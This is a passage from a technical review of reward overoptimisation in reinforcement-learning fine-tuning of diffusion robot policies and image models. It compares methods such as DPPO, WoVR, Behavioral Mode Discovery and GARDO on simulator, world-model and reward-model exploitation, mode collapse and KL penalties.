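### Comparison with weighted and critic-based training

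Ren and colleagues compared DPPO with reward-weighted fine-tuning and several methods that learn a critic. Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later repeated much of the comparison in *DIA*. In the tasks below, the robot puts a can in a bin (Can), fits a square nut over a rod (Square), or uses two arms to move a hammer between containers (Transport). All the methods fine-tune the same kind of pretrained policy, and the figures are final success rates in the simulator.

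| Method | How it uses the reward | Can | Square | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | Policy gradient on denoising steps | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Reward-weighted | Weights attempts by their return | 89% | 86% | 0% |
| Advantage-weighted | Weights attempts by return relative to a prediction | 27% | 39% | 7% |
| IDQL | Selects actions with a critic | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| DIPO | Moves actions up the critic's gradient, then imitates them | 87% | 51% | 0% |
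| Diffusion Q-learning | Sends the critic's gradient through the denoiser | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Diffusion Q-learning did well on fixed datasets but fails completely here, although the reward is correct and the critic trains on new experience. Ren and colleagues blame the critic, which has to judge long action chunks when success is the only reward, and which pushes the policy in a bad direction when it misjudges them. Once the success rate reaches zero, the robot earns no more rewards and can't recover.

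The policy may plausibly be exploiting its critic here, but neither group reports the critic's predictions, so unstable training could also be the cause. If a method learns a critic and optimises the critic's score, that score can be wrong even when the reward is correct.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, also found DPPO the strongest of these existing methods. Their own method matched DPPO on manipulation and beat it on locomotion. Starting from random weights, however, DPPO learned less efficiently than ordinary PPO with a simple network. Yang and colleagues suggest that the many extra denoising decisions make credit assignment harder. DPPO's advantage therefore seems to depend on having a good reference policy.

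### Exploration near the demonstrations

Ren and colleagues' explanation is that a diffusion policy explores close to the demonstrated actions. A Gaussian policy adds noise once, to its finished action, whereas each denoising step in a diffusion policy adds some noise and also pulls the action chunk back towards what the denoiser learned from demonstrations. The actions in a chunk also vary together rather than independently.

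Ren and colleagues tested this on a task called Avoid, in which a robot arm has to cross a table without hitting obstacles. At the first iteration of fine-tuning, the diffusion policy's paths spread widely around the demonstrated routes, while a Gaussian policy's paths were less structured and a Gaussian mixture's spread less widely. This may explain why they did not need a KL penalty, although the plots show only the start of exploration.

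Staying close to the demonstrations isn't always desirable. Sohal and colleagues' method, DIA, changes only how DPPO assigns credit. It learns the value of partly denoised action chunks, so it can reward the denoising step that improved the outcome. With the same task reward, DIA moved further from the demonstrations than DPPO and performed better. In the Avoid task, it found more direct routes, while DPPO kept closer to the reference policy's curved paths.

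The difference was largest in a simulated kitchen where the robot had to complete four subtasks and no demonstration contained all four. DIA completed all four in 69% of attempts, while DPPO and the reference policy never did. Distance from the reference policy is therefore not a measure of damage, because moving away from it allows reward hacking only when the score is wrong and can otherwise lead to better behaviour.

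### Exploiting the simulator's physics

Ren and colleagues' furniture test, in which a robot inserts a table leg and screws it in, checks whether a policy has exploited the simulator. They tested the two policies described earlier and a Gaussian policy penalised for straying from its imitation-trained version. The experimenter didn't know which policy was running.

| Policy after fine-tuning | Success in simulation | Success on hardware |
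|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 88% | 0% |
| Gaussian with an imitation penalty | 53% | 50% |
| Diffusion (DPPO) | Not compared here | 80% |

The two Gaussian rows show overoptimisation. Removing the penalty that kept the policy near its demonstrations raised simulated success by 35 percentage points but reduced hardware success to zero. The penalised policy succeeded half the time on the same equipment, so faulty sensors or a badly calibrated arm can't explain the failure. The unpenalised policy had evidently learned jittery movements that worked only under the simulator's physics.

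The diffusion policy shows no comparable exploitation, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. Ren and colleagues added random noise to the diffusion policy's actions during training, to imitate an imperfect motor controller. This noise makes it harder for a policy to rely on movements that need unrealistically precise control. They trained the Gaussian policy without the noise, because its success rate fell to zero with it. Tolerating the noise is an advantage of the diffusion policy, but the noise may account for much of the successful transfer.

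The sample is also small. With 20 attempts, a success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%, which clearly separates the diffusion policy from the unpenalised Gaussian policy but not from the penalised one.

### Counting the modes that survive

Fine-tuning on a correct reward often also makes the policy lose some of its modes, or ways of doing the task, which the success rate does not measure. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, measured this loss with 1,024 simulated attempts per policy. For each task they listed the possible modes in advance, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and a program assigned every attempt to one of them. They trained on hand-written rewards for progress and judged success separately.

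They report two measures of diversity. Mode coverage is the number of modes in which the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. Entropy measures how evenly the policy uses the $K$ modes:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_K p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attempts in mode $i$. Entropy is 1 when all modes are equally common and 0 when only one remains.

Entropy and coverage can give different results. A reference policy that lifts a peg from either end but usually drops it has high entropy and no coverage. A mode that appears in only a few attempts can still count as covered. Entropy is therefore the better measure of whether fine-tuning removed behaviour.

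Longhini and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning a diffusion policy. Direct fine-tuning uses DPPO to train the last 10 denoising steps. Residual fine-tuning freezes the policy and learns a small correction to add to its actions. The third method is noise-space steering. Each entry gives modes covered, then entropy, both averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Reference policy | Direct | Residual | Noise-space |
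|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach past a bar (2 modes) | 0; 0.99 | 2; 0.97 | 2; 0.98 | 2; 0.97 |
| Lift a peg (2) | 0; 0.97 | 1; 0.02 | 1; 0.00 | 0.7; 0.98 |
| Walk to one of four goals (4) | 0; 0.96 | 1.7; 0.15 | 3.7; 0.90 | 1; 0.00 |
| Avoid (24) | 20; 0.63 | 1; 0.00 | 1; 0.00 | 2; 0.01 |
| Kitchen (24) | 0; 0.33 | 1; 0.00 | 1; 0.00 | 1; 0.01 |

Success was at least 98% in every fine-tuned entry except noise-space steering on the peg, where it was 78%. In the kitchen, the residual method succeeded in every attempt but always used the same one of the 24 possible sequences, which the success rate alone would not show.

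No method reliably preserves diversity. The residual method kept nearly all the walking directions, perhaps because a small correction can improve the robot's steps without changing where it goes. In Avoid, the same method lost all but one route. Freezing the denoiser doesn't help by itself, since noise-space steering can stop selecting the noise that leads to the other modes.

The loss of modes also depends on how well the reward matches the demonstrations. In a simple navigation test, Longhini and colleagues rotated the four goals away from where the demonstrations ended. After a small rotation, a version of DPPO that trains only two denoising steps covered 2.3 of the four modes, and the residual method covered all four. After a larger rotation, DPPO covered 1.7 and the residual method covered two.

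### Modes missing before reward training

Some of the missing modes may never have been in the reference policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ordinary diffusion policies by imitation alone to push the T-shaped block. They started the block exactly opposite its target orientation, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image.

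The policies still collapsed. Across 10 training runs, an average of 97.6% of attempts turned the block in that run's preferred direction, and eight of the 10 policies never turned it the other way. The preferred direction varied between runs, so neither the task nor the data favoured one. On two tasks with four modes each, one mode was missing. The usual argument for diffusion policies is that they can represent several modes, but these results show that this doesn't guarantee a trained policy will use them.

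Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to training. Action chunks have few dimensions compared with images, so chunks from different modes overlap once noise is added. At high noise levels the best prediction is an average of the modes, and the denoiser has to separate them as the noise falls. An ideal denoiser calculated directly from the demonstrations separates them and produces both directions about equally often. At the noise level where the modes separate, the trained network's response to differences that should decide the direction was only 5.6% as strong as the ideal denoiser's. With such a weak response, a small bias can send nearly every sample in the same direction.

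Their remedy pairs each demonstrated chunk with similar noise from the same training batch instead of random noise, so that different regions of noise lead to different modes. The less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of attempts, and the block still covered the target as well as before. However, restoring modes can lower the success rate. On an object-rotation task, it fell from 87% to 73%, largely because the recovered mode worked only 40% of the time.

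A study of reward training must therefore count the modes in the reference policy as well as in the final one. Longhini and colleagues did this in Avoid and found that the reference policy covered 20 of 24 modes, so reward training removed nearly all of them.

In the kitchen task, fine-tuning reduced the policy from three sequences of subtasks to one, a smaller loss of diversity than "1 of 24" suggests. The 24 modes are the possible orders in which a robot could complete three of the four subtasks. The reference policy never completed three, and produced only three different sequences of two subtasks. Fine-tuning kept one of those sequences and extended it.

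### A bonus for distinguishable behaviour

Longhini and colleagues' remedy, Behavioral Mode Discovery, rewards a policy for keeping its behaviours distinct, without needing a list of modes:

1. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a code $z$ at random from a small set and keeps it fixed.
2. A steering policy uses the code and the current state to choose the diffusion policy's starting noise.
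3. A classifier $q$ tries to guess the code from the state $s$ that the robot reaches.
4. The robot earns a bonus when the guess is good:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\right)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the code, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. With four equally likely codes, a classifier that assigns probability 1 to the right one gives a bonus of $\lambda\log4$, or about $1.4\lambda$. If every code leads to the same behaviour, the classifier can do no better than chance and the bonus is zero. The average bonus is a lower bound on $\lambda$ times the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the code.

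Training begins with the bonus alone, so that the steering policy finds the existing modes before the task reward can favour one of them. These are the results for noise-space steering with and without the bonus:

| Task | Success | Modes covered | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to one of four goals | 100% → 97% | 1 → 3.7 | 0.00 → 0.91 |
| Avoid | 100% → 100% | 2 → 10 | 0.01 → 0.58 |
| Kitchen | 99% → 82% | 1 → 2.3 | 0.01 → 0.30 |

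With the bonus, entropy returned almost to the reference policy's level in all three tasks, although coverage on Avoid was still only half the reference policy's. The bonus did not prevent the policy from collapsing to one mode with direct fine-tuning on the peg task.

The bonus is also a learned score, and a policy can increase it without doing what the designer wanted. If two codes lead to slightly different paths to the same goal, they are easy to tell apart, so the policy receives the bonus without adding a mode. This is why four codes preserved only three of the four modes in the navigation test with rotated goals. Eight codes preserved all four with the residual method, but made direct fine-tuning less successful. A large $\lambda$ lowers task success because the bonus outweighs the task reward.

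### Whether losing modes is overoptimisation

Losing modes under a correct reward isn't overoptimisation if the true outcome is task success. Success rose in nearly all of these experiments, and a policy that always takes one good route satisfies the reward.

However, the shared target from the theory preserves modes that score equally. One possible explanation for their disappearance is that longer routes earn less discounted reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by 0.99 per step. A 60-step route is then worth 0.55 and an 80-step route 0.45. At $\beta=0.02$, that difference multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter route by nearly 150. Longhini and colleagues suspect that differences in length caused the collapse in Avoid. Dropping the longer routes is correct if the designer wants speed, but if the discount is there only to make training easier, the policy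 loses diversity in exchange for speed the designer didn't ask for.

A mode can also disappear because the reference policy performs it poorly. If one way of grasping a peg succeeds 20% of the time and another 10%, the first earns more reward and becomes more common. The policy then gets more training on the first grasp and may never improve at the second, even if the second could have worked just as well.

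The case for calling this harmful is that a route that works in training may be blocked later. If the designer also cares about robustness to such changes, it is part of the true outcome, and a policy could in principle overoptimise a reward that omits it. None of these experiments demonstrates a loss of robustness. When Longhini and colleagues disabled one joint of the walking robot, the collapsed policy reached a goal in 98% of attempts, against 69% for the diverse one. But the collapsed policy had trained with the fault present, so it could have settled on a direction the damaged robot could manage. The diverse policy kept using all four directions, and its success ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the direction.

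Diversity helps only if there is a way to select the right mode. Suppose two routes are equally good and one of them, chosen at random, is blocked after training. A policy that has collapsed to one route succeeds half the time on average, and so does a policy that picks a route at random without detecting the obstacle. The diverse policy does better if it can detect the obstacle and respond, or if it can try again. With three independent tries it would succeed 87.5% of the time, while the collapsed policy would stay at 50%.

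A fair test would block routes only after training, allow retries and compare both policies with the reference policy. Until someone runs that test, mode collapse under a correct reward is best described as a loss of options whose importance depends on how the robot will be used.

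## Training in learned world models and on physical robots

Most real tasks have no hand-written simulator, and training on a physical robot is slow. Some groups therefore train policies inside a learned world model, usually a video generator that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next actions. Others train on the robot itself and use a reward model to score each attempt.

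Training in learned world models and on physical robots is closer to practical use than the simulated experiments in earlier sections, but the studies have fewer controls. Several of the most informative studies also use policies that aren't diffusion models, so they can show how a world model or reward model fails but not how a diffusion policy would respond.

### How a policy exploits a world model

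During training, the policy chooses actions, the world model generates the next images, and the policy acts again on those images until the attempt ends. A reward model then scores the generated video. The proxy score therefore depends on two learned models, and the amount by which it overestimates the true outcome has two parts:

$$\mathbb E_{\hat M}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{M}[r]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\hat M}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{M}[\hat r]}_{\text{world-model error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{M}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{M}[r]}_{\text{reward-model error}}$$

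Here $M$ is the real environment, $\hat M$ is the world model, $r$ is the true outcome and $\hat r$ is the learned reward, with the same policy throughout. A researcher can measure the two parts separately by running the policy on the real robot and scoring videos of the runs with the same reward model.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between generated and real outcomes. They give two reasons why it gets worse during training. The world model generates each new set of frames from its own earlier frames, so small errors grow over an attempt. Also, as the policy changes, its actions move away from those in the world model's training data.

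The errors also tend to favour success, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. These include few missed grasps, so a world model trained on them may generate a video of the object in the gripper when the grasp should have missed. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that such hallucinated success was the most common failure of world models trained on human-collected data.

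Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six world models trained on expert demonstrations. They ran the same actions in each model and in a simulator, then compared the robot's hand movements in the generated videos with those in the simulator. The error was 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher for actions unlike the experts', including a fixed penalty for visibly broken videos. Some videos showed distorted or vanishing arms, while others looked fine but showed movements that the actions didn't produce.

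A policy can exploit a world model's errors only if the model rates some actions that fail in reality above actions that work. Overrating every action equally would give none of them an advantage. A high rate of hallucinated success therefore doesn't by itself predict that training will make a policy worse.

### Limiting hallucinated success in WoVR

Jiang and colleagues mostly trained OpenVLA-OFT, a large vision-language policy that isn't a diffusion model. They used GRPO with a proxy score from a small image classifier, which labelled each generated frame by whether it showed a completed task. The true outcome was success in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that stood in for the real world.

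In the training curves, success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap between the proxy score and the true outcome grew, but there was no demonstrated fall in the true outcome.

WoVR limits the problem in three ways:

1. **A steadier video model.** Each new set of frames depends on the first real image as well as the most recent generated ones, which stops the scene from drifting. Training also adds a little noise to the recent frames, so that the model learns to cope with its own imperfect output.
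2. **Shorter generated attempts.** Some attempts start from recorded states shortly before the critical moment, especially moments at which the current policy tends to fail.
3. **A refreshed world model.** After a first stage of policy training, the researchers collect new attempts with the improved policy and retrain the world model on them.

The second measure works because errors accumulate as the generated video gets longer. LPIPS, the visual-difference score used earlier for image diversity, here compares generated video with real video, so lower is better. In WoVR's own world model, it rose from 0.047 for 128-frame videos to 0.091 for 512-frame ones. In a hypothetical case where each set of eight frames has a 2% chance of a serious error, a 512-frame attempt would go wrong 73% of the time, but one that starts 64 frames before the end would go wrong only 15% of the time.

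Jiang and colleagues removed the second and third measures separately. These are average success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks, starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| World model not refreshed, 1,500 recorded attempts | 75.8% |
| World model not refreshed, 2,500 recorded attempts | 77.5% |
| Refreshed, but every attempt starts from the beginning | 79.7% |
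| Full method | 82.5% |

The refreshed world model was also trained on 2,500 recorded attempts, but 1,000 of them came from the improved policy, so recent attempts were more useful than the same number of older ones. Most of the improvement came without any refresh, however, so a world model that hallucinates can still be useful for training.

Results from WMPO, an earlier method that treats its world model as an ordinary simulator, support this. WMPO raised average success across the four groups of tasks from 40.5% to 50.9%, whereas reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO with the same 2,500 attempts reached 44.6%. On the group with the longest tasks, success stayed at 13.8% with WMPO but rose to 35.8% with WoVR.

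The policies also improved on physical robot arms. Each row below averages three tasks with 30 attempts per task.

| Robot and policy | Before | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, OpenVLA-OFT | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper, OpenVLA-OFT | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| AgileX Piper, π0.5 (flow-matching) | 34.4% | Not tested | 56.7% |

Only the last row involves the kind of policy this report covers. It shows that a flow-matching policy can improve through training in a world model that limits hallucination. The experiment had no comparison with a world model that lacks those limits, so it doesn't show whether the policy would have exploited one.

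### A reproduction in which success fell

Chen and colleagues reported a much worse outcome when they reproduced VLAW, a published method that alternates between updating a world model and updating a policy. In each round, the policy learns by imitating selected attempts, some from the actual environment and some generated by the world model. The reproduction used CtrlWorld as the world model and Qwen-OFT, which isn't a diffusion model, as the policy. They measured the policy's true success rate over 100 episodes of one task in the RoboTwin simulator.

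| Stage | Success |
|---|---|
| Before training | 59% |
| After round 1 | 46% |
| After round 2 | 14% |

With 100 episodes per stage, the first drop could partly be chance, but the total fall of 45 percentage points can't be.

An example from a different task, in which the robot had to pick up a cup and empty it, shows what may have gone wrong. The world model generated a video of the robot lifting the cup and pouring, but when Chen and colleagues ran the same actions in the simulator, the cup stayed where it was. An attempt like this could enter the training data as a success.

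Occasional hallucinated successes would not be enough to explain the decline. Suppose the policy succeeds in 59% of attempts, and the world model shows success in all of those and in a fifth of the others. Then 88% of the attempts that look successful are real successes, so imitating them should still improve the policy. Under the reweighting formula, selection lowers the success rate only if real failures look successful more often than real successes do.

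The generated images could also harm the policy directly. The policy learns which action to take for each image, but an image may show the robot somewhere its actions would not have put it. If a video shows a cup securely in the gripper after a grasp that would have missed, the policy may learn to start lifting too early. Chen and colleagues suspected that the generated attempts both showed false progress and didn't follow the actions, but the reproduction doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't report success inside the world model for each round, so we can't confirm that this proxy score rose as real success fell.

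They then added two filters. The first kept generated attempts that a reward model scored above 0.8 for progress. The second compared the robot's movements in the video with the movements that its actions should have produced. In the first round with CtrlWorld, 962 of 3,000 attempts passed the first filter and 452 passed both. More than half of the attempts that appeared to make good progress failed the second filter, but that share depends on the chosen cut-off and isn't a rate of hallucination.

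Success on the cup-emptying task rose from 52% to 57% over two rounds with the filters. It rose to 65% with Chen and colleagues' own world model, which they trained on a wider range of actions. The filters probably helped, but the decline without them was on a different task, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison.

The same procedure gave mixed results on physical robots, with 25 attempts per policy. CtrlWorld raised success on two tasks, left it at 40% on a box-packing task, and lowered it from 72% to 64%, a difference of only two attempts, on a task of putting pens in a holder. Chen and colleagues' world model raised success on all four tasks by 16 to 20 points.

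### A diffusion policy steered inside a world model

Yin and colleagues ran the most relevant world-model experiment, because they trained a diffusion policy and tested it on a real robot. Their main idea was to give the world model better data. A vision-language model proposed small tasks, such as putting a carrot near a bowl, and a general-purpose robot policy attempted them with little supervision, sometimes overnight. Over 30 hours, this produced many missed grasps, slips and collisions as well as successes.

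The benefit was largest for videos of failures. The table gives LPIPS (lower is better) between generated and real videos for the same actions.

| Type of video | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

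With equal amounts of data, the two world models predicted successes about equally well, but the one trained on play was clearly better at predicting failures. Testing only on successful attempts would have hidden most of this difference.

The world model trained on play also predicted how well policies would do on the real robot. Across 18 policies, some diffusion policies and others versions of the flow-matching policy π0, its predicted success rates correlated at 0.88 with the measured ones. Those policies had trained only on human demonstrations, so the result doesn't cover policies optimised inside the world model.

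For the training experiment, Yin and colleagues started with diffusion policies that had learned from only 5 to 10 demonstrations. They used noise-space steering entirely inside the world model. The reward was the change in a learned estimate $\hat p$ of task progress, which adds up to a simple total over an attempt:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(\hat p(s_{t+1})-\hat p(s_t)\bigr)=\hat p(s_T)-\hat p(s_0)$$

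Apart from discounting, the policy therefore earned a high score by making the last generated state look complete. Repeatedly moving backwards and forwards gained it nothing, but it could still be rewarded if that last state falsely showed success.

The researchers tested each checkpoint with 20 attempts on the real robot. The tasks were taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. Training in the play-based world model improved real-world success by up to 65%. They give this figure relative to the starting policy in one place and relative to training in the demonstration-based world model in another. The improved policies grasped more reliably and recovered from positions they had never trained on.

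The same kind of training was unstable in the world model built from demonstrations. The policy exploited failures that the world model didn't recognise, and its real-world success fell. Since the steering method was the same, the difference probably came from the world model. The play-based model was also trained on five times as much data, but the six-hour comparison above suggests that the type of data matters too.

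Better data did not fully remove the problem. Yin and colleagues observed that prolonged training could keep raising success in the world model while lowering it on the real robot. They attribute this to small errors in depth, contact or control, which shift the boundary between success and failure. This is overoptimisation of a diffusion policy with the true outcome measured on hardware, though they describe it qualitatively and don't say how often it occurred. They recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training.

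In several runs with weaker world models, policies learned actions that made no sense in reality but scored highly in generated videos. Many of these policies still worked well on the robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the strange actions were responses to images that the real camera never produces. If so, reward hacking inside a world model is a warning sign but doesn't reliably predict failure on the robot.

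### Learning on a robot from a reward model

Training on the physical robot removes the world-model error but not the reward-model error. RoboReward and Robometer, two reward models that Luo and colleagues tested in the drawer experiments, have also supplied rewards for learning on real robots.

*RoboReward* first measured how reward errors affect learning in Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It trained vision-language models to score whole videos and used noise-space steering to improve a diffusion policy with each set of scores. The simulator supplied the true success rate. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's success signal, but those trained on a learned yes-or-no score did much worse.

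They also compared reward models at different stages of training and found that more accurate ones led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Because these reward models ranged from untrained to fully trained, the correlation mostly shows that a good reward model works better than a poor one. It doesn't rule out a specific blind spot of the kind Luo and colleagues found with the two drawers.

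On a physical robot, rewards from the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward led to higher success than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's vision-language model for robotics. Human ratings worked better than either, which shows that the robot could have learned more from a better reward. The shortfall doesn't establish that the policy exploited the learned rewards, because it could come from ordinary noise in the scores.

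General-purpose models make substantial scoring errors. The RoboReward benchmark compares models' scores from 1 to 5 with human-checked labels on 2,831 robot videos, and none of the 22 models tested did well on every kind of task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) lists average errors of 0.67 points for RoboReward's larger model, 0.69 for GPT-5-mini and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages weight overrated failures and underrated successes equally, although a policy can exploit only overrated failures.

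Liang and colleagues compared RoboReward and Robometer during learning on a Franka arm. They used noise-space steering on the flow-matching policy π0 for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes of robot time. A person's only task was to return the objects to their places between attempts, and the reward model supplied the feedback. The table gives success over 20 evaluation attempts.

| Task | Before learning | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
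|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

They attribute the gap to false positives. RoboReward frequently gave its highest score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. The system treated that score as success and ended the attempt, so the robot was rewarded for the mistake and lost the chance to correct it. In the second task, a false success in the first stage also moved the robot on to the lid before the corn was in the pot, which could explain why RoboReward produced no improvement on that task.

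Checking for success repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a reward model checks after every eight actions, or 30 times in a 240-step attempt, and wrongly detects success in 3% of checks. If the errors were independent, 60% of failed attempts would end with a false success. Errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, so the actual figure would be lower, but a reward model that is accurate on finished videos may still be unreliable for deciding when to stop an attempt.

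This may have put RoboReward at a disadvantage, because it was designed to score finished attempts, whereas Robometer was trained to judge progress and success at every frame. Liang and colleagues also used RoboReward's smaller, 4-billion-parameter version. The comparison doesn't show how RoboReward would have performed in its intended role. The difference of six attempts out of 20 on the bowl task could also be due to chance, although the difference of 10 on the corn task is less likely to be.

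Robometer succeeded here but failed in the drawer experiments. Liang and colleagues report that their robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object. The results probably differ because a bowl looks quite different from the other objects on the table, while two drawers in one cabinet look much the same. In Liang and colleagues' own tests, Robometer preferred the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks. This is a good result for telling tasks apart, but it is weak evidence that Robometer can distinguish near-identical objects in one scene.

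Reward models can also select training data. Liang and colleagues used several methods to pick 100 short segments from a collection of unlabelled robot recordings, then fine-tuned π0.5 on each selection. Across two tasks, fine-tuning on the segments chosen by the reward model Robometer gave 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative. The other methods often found segments of the right task, but more of those segments showed failed or clumsy attempts.

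### Why the causes and frequency remain uncertain

These experiments show that optimising a learned score can make real behaviour worse, sometimes much worse. They provide much less evidence about the cause. A fall in success could come from the world model, the reward model, unstable training or too little data, and few of the studies include a run with a correct reward for comparison, as Luo and colleagues' hardware test did.

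When a policy is trained in a world model, the most useful record would contain three numbers for each checkpoint: the reward model's score on generated videos, its score on videos of real attempts, and actual success. If the score on generated videos stays high while the score on real videos falls, the policy is exploiting the world model. If both scores stay high while success falls, it is exploiting the reward model. Jiang and colleagues' curves omit the score on real videos, so they show the total gap but not its source.

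Small samples make a gradual decline easy to miss. A researcher would need about 290 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 70%. Most of the robot trials above used 20 to 30 attempts per task, which is enough to detect a collapse or a large improvement but not the early stages of overoptimisation.

How often such failures occur is even less certain, because researchers have little reason to publish a method that made their robot worse. The fall from 59% to 14% appears in an appendix, where Chen and colleagues use it to explain why they changed VLAW's procedure. Yin and colleagues, whose paper presents a successful method, also put most of their observations about exploitation in an appendix. Published results include more improvements than declines, but they probably would even if declines were common during development.

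## Experiments that limit how far the policy moves

Learned scores tend to be most reliable on behaviour that resembles their training data, so many remedies keep the optimised policy close to the reference. Developers can penalise deviation from the reference policy, search only over the denoiser's starting noise, or stop training early.

Keeping a policy near the reference policy makes it less likely to produce off-data samples that score too highly, but doesn't help when optimisation makes the policy repeat a familiar mistake more often. The drawer-opening robot opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before any reward training, so a policy can make this mistake much more often without producing any unfamiliar movement.

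### KL penalties on image models

A KL penalty on every sample reduces the damage from overoptimisation, but it also slows real improvement. In the counting experiment of He and colleagues, the score was close to the actual goal, so there was little overoptimisation to prevent. After 2,000 steps, accuracy on one to nine objects was 77% without a penalty, 56% with a coefficient of 0.01 and 41% with a coefficient of 0.04.

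Their own method, GARDO, penalises only images whose high score looks suspicious. It measures suspicion by comparing the proxy score $r$ with two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor $r_1$ and ImageReward $r_2$:

$$U(x)=w(r(x))-\tfrac12\bigl[w(r_1(x))+w(r_2(x))\bigr]$$

Here $w$ is the share of the other images in the batch that score lower. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text legibility but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers has $U=0.65$. The KL penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest $U$.

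GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. To encourage variety, it multiplies the update weight of each above-average image by that image's distance from the most similar image in its group.

These results are from after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. The runs with no penalty and those with a penalty on every image leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

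| Model | GenEval (optimised) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | **10.17** | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | **0.95** | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | **0.95** | 9.27 | **24.95** |

HPSv3 is the fairest check because GARDO uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to decide which images to penalise. GARDO prevented most of the damage by this measure without lowering the final GenEval score. The ordinary penalty still gave the best HPSv3 score, so GARDO improved the trade-off but didn't remove it. The table doesn't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of replacing the reference model.

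Kang and colleagues kept the penalty on every sample and changed how the reward reaches the denoiser. Their method, soft-Q fine-tuning, minimises

$$\mathbb E\left[-\gamma^{\,k-1}\,r\bigl(f(x_{k-1})\bigr)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_k)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x_k)\bigr)\right]$$

At noise level $k$, the model $p_\theta$ takes one denoising step from $x_k$ to $x_{k-1}$. A second network $f$, called a consistency model, then predicts the finished image in one pass, and the scorer rates that prediction. The gradient therefore passes through only one denoising step. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of noisy steps, where the prediction is least reliable, and the KL term compares the model's step with that of the original model $p_0$.

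Kang and colleagues also added KL penalties to DDPO and DRaFT, then varied the coefficient for both methods and for soft-Q fine-tuning. At the same reward, soft-Q fine-tuning mostly gave better prompt alignment and diversity than the other two. Without the discount, it eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but alignment and diversity fell sharply. SEIKO's ImageReward had collapsed despite its KL penalty, so the effect of a penalty depends heavily on the optimiser used with it.

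Kang and colleagues tested soft-Q fine-tuning only on images, but it could probably work for control, because some offline methods already follow a critic's gradient through a one-step estimate of the finished action.

### KL penalties on diffusion policies

The probability of a diffusion policy's finished action is hard to compute, which makes a direct KL penalty difficult. Wang and colleagues argue that the imitation loss in Diffusion Q-learning already keeps the policy close to the data. But the policy can still produce some actions unlike those in the data without raising that loss much.

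*Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises each denoising step instead:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)\,\|\,\pi_0(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)\bigr)\right]$$

Each term compares two Gaussians. If they have the same variance $\sigma_k^2$, the term is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_k^2$. The sum is at least as large as the KL divergence between finished actions, because two policies can reach the same action by different denoising paths.

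The paper proves that the optimal policy is still the same as under an ordinary KL penalty. This result is exact only if the starting noise carries no information about the finished action. That is a reasonable approximation when the sampler adds a lot of fresh noise, but it fails for a deterministic sampler, where the starting noise fully determines the action.

*Diffusion Policies creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way to compute the penalty, for a policy that turns noise directly into an action $a_\theta$. It uses two diffusion models, one trained on recorded actions and the other on the policy's own. Each supplies a score function, the gradient of the log-probability, and the difference between the two gives the gradient of the penalty:

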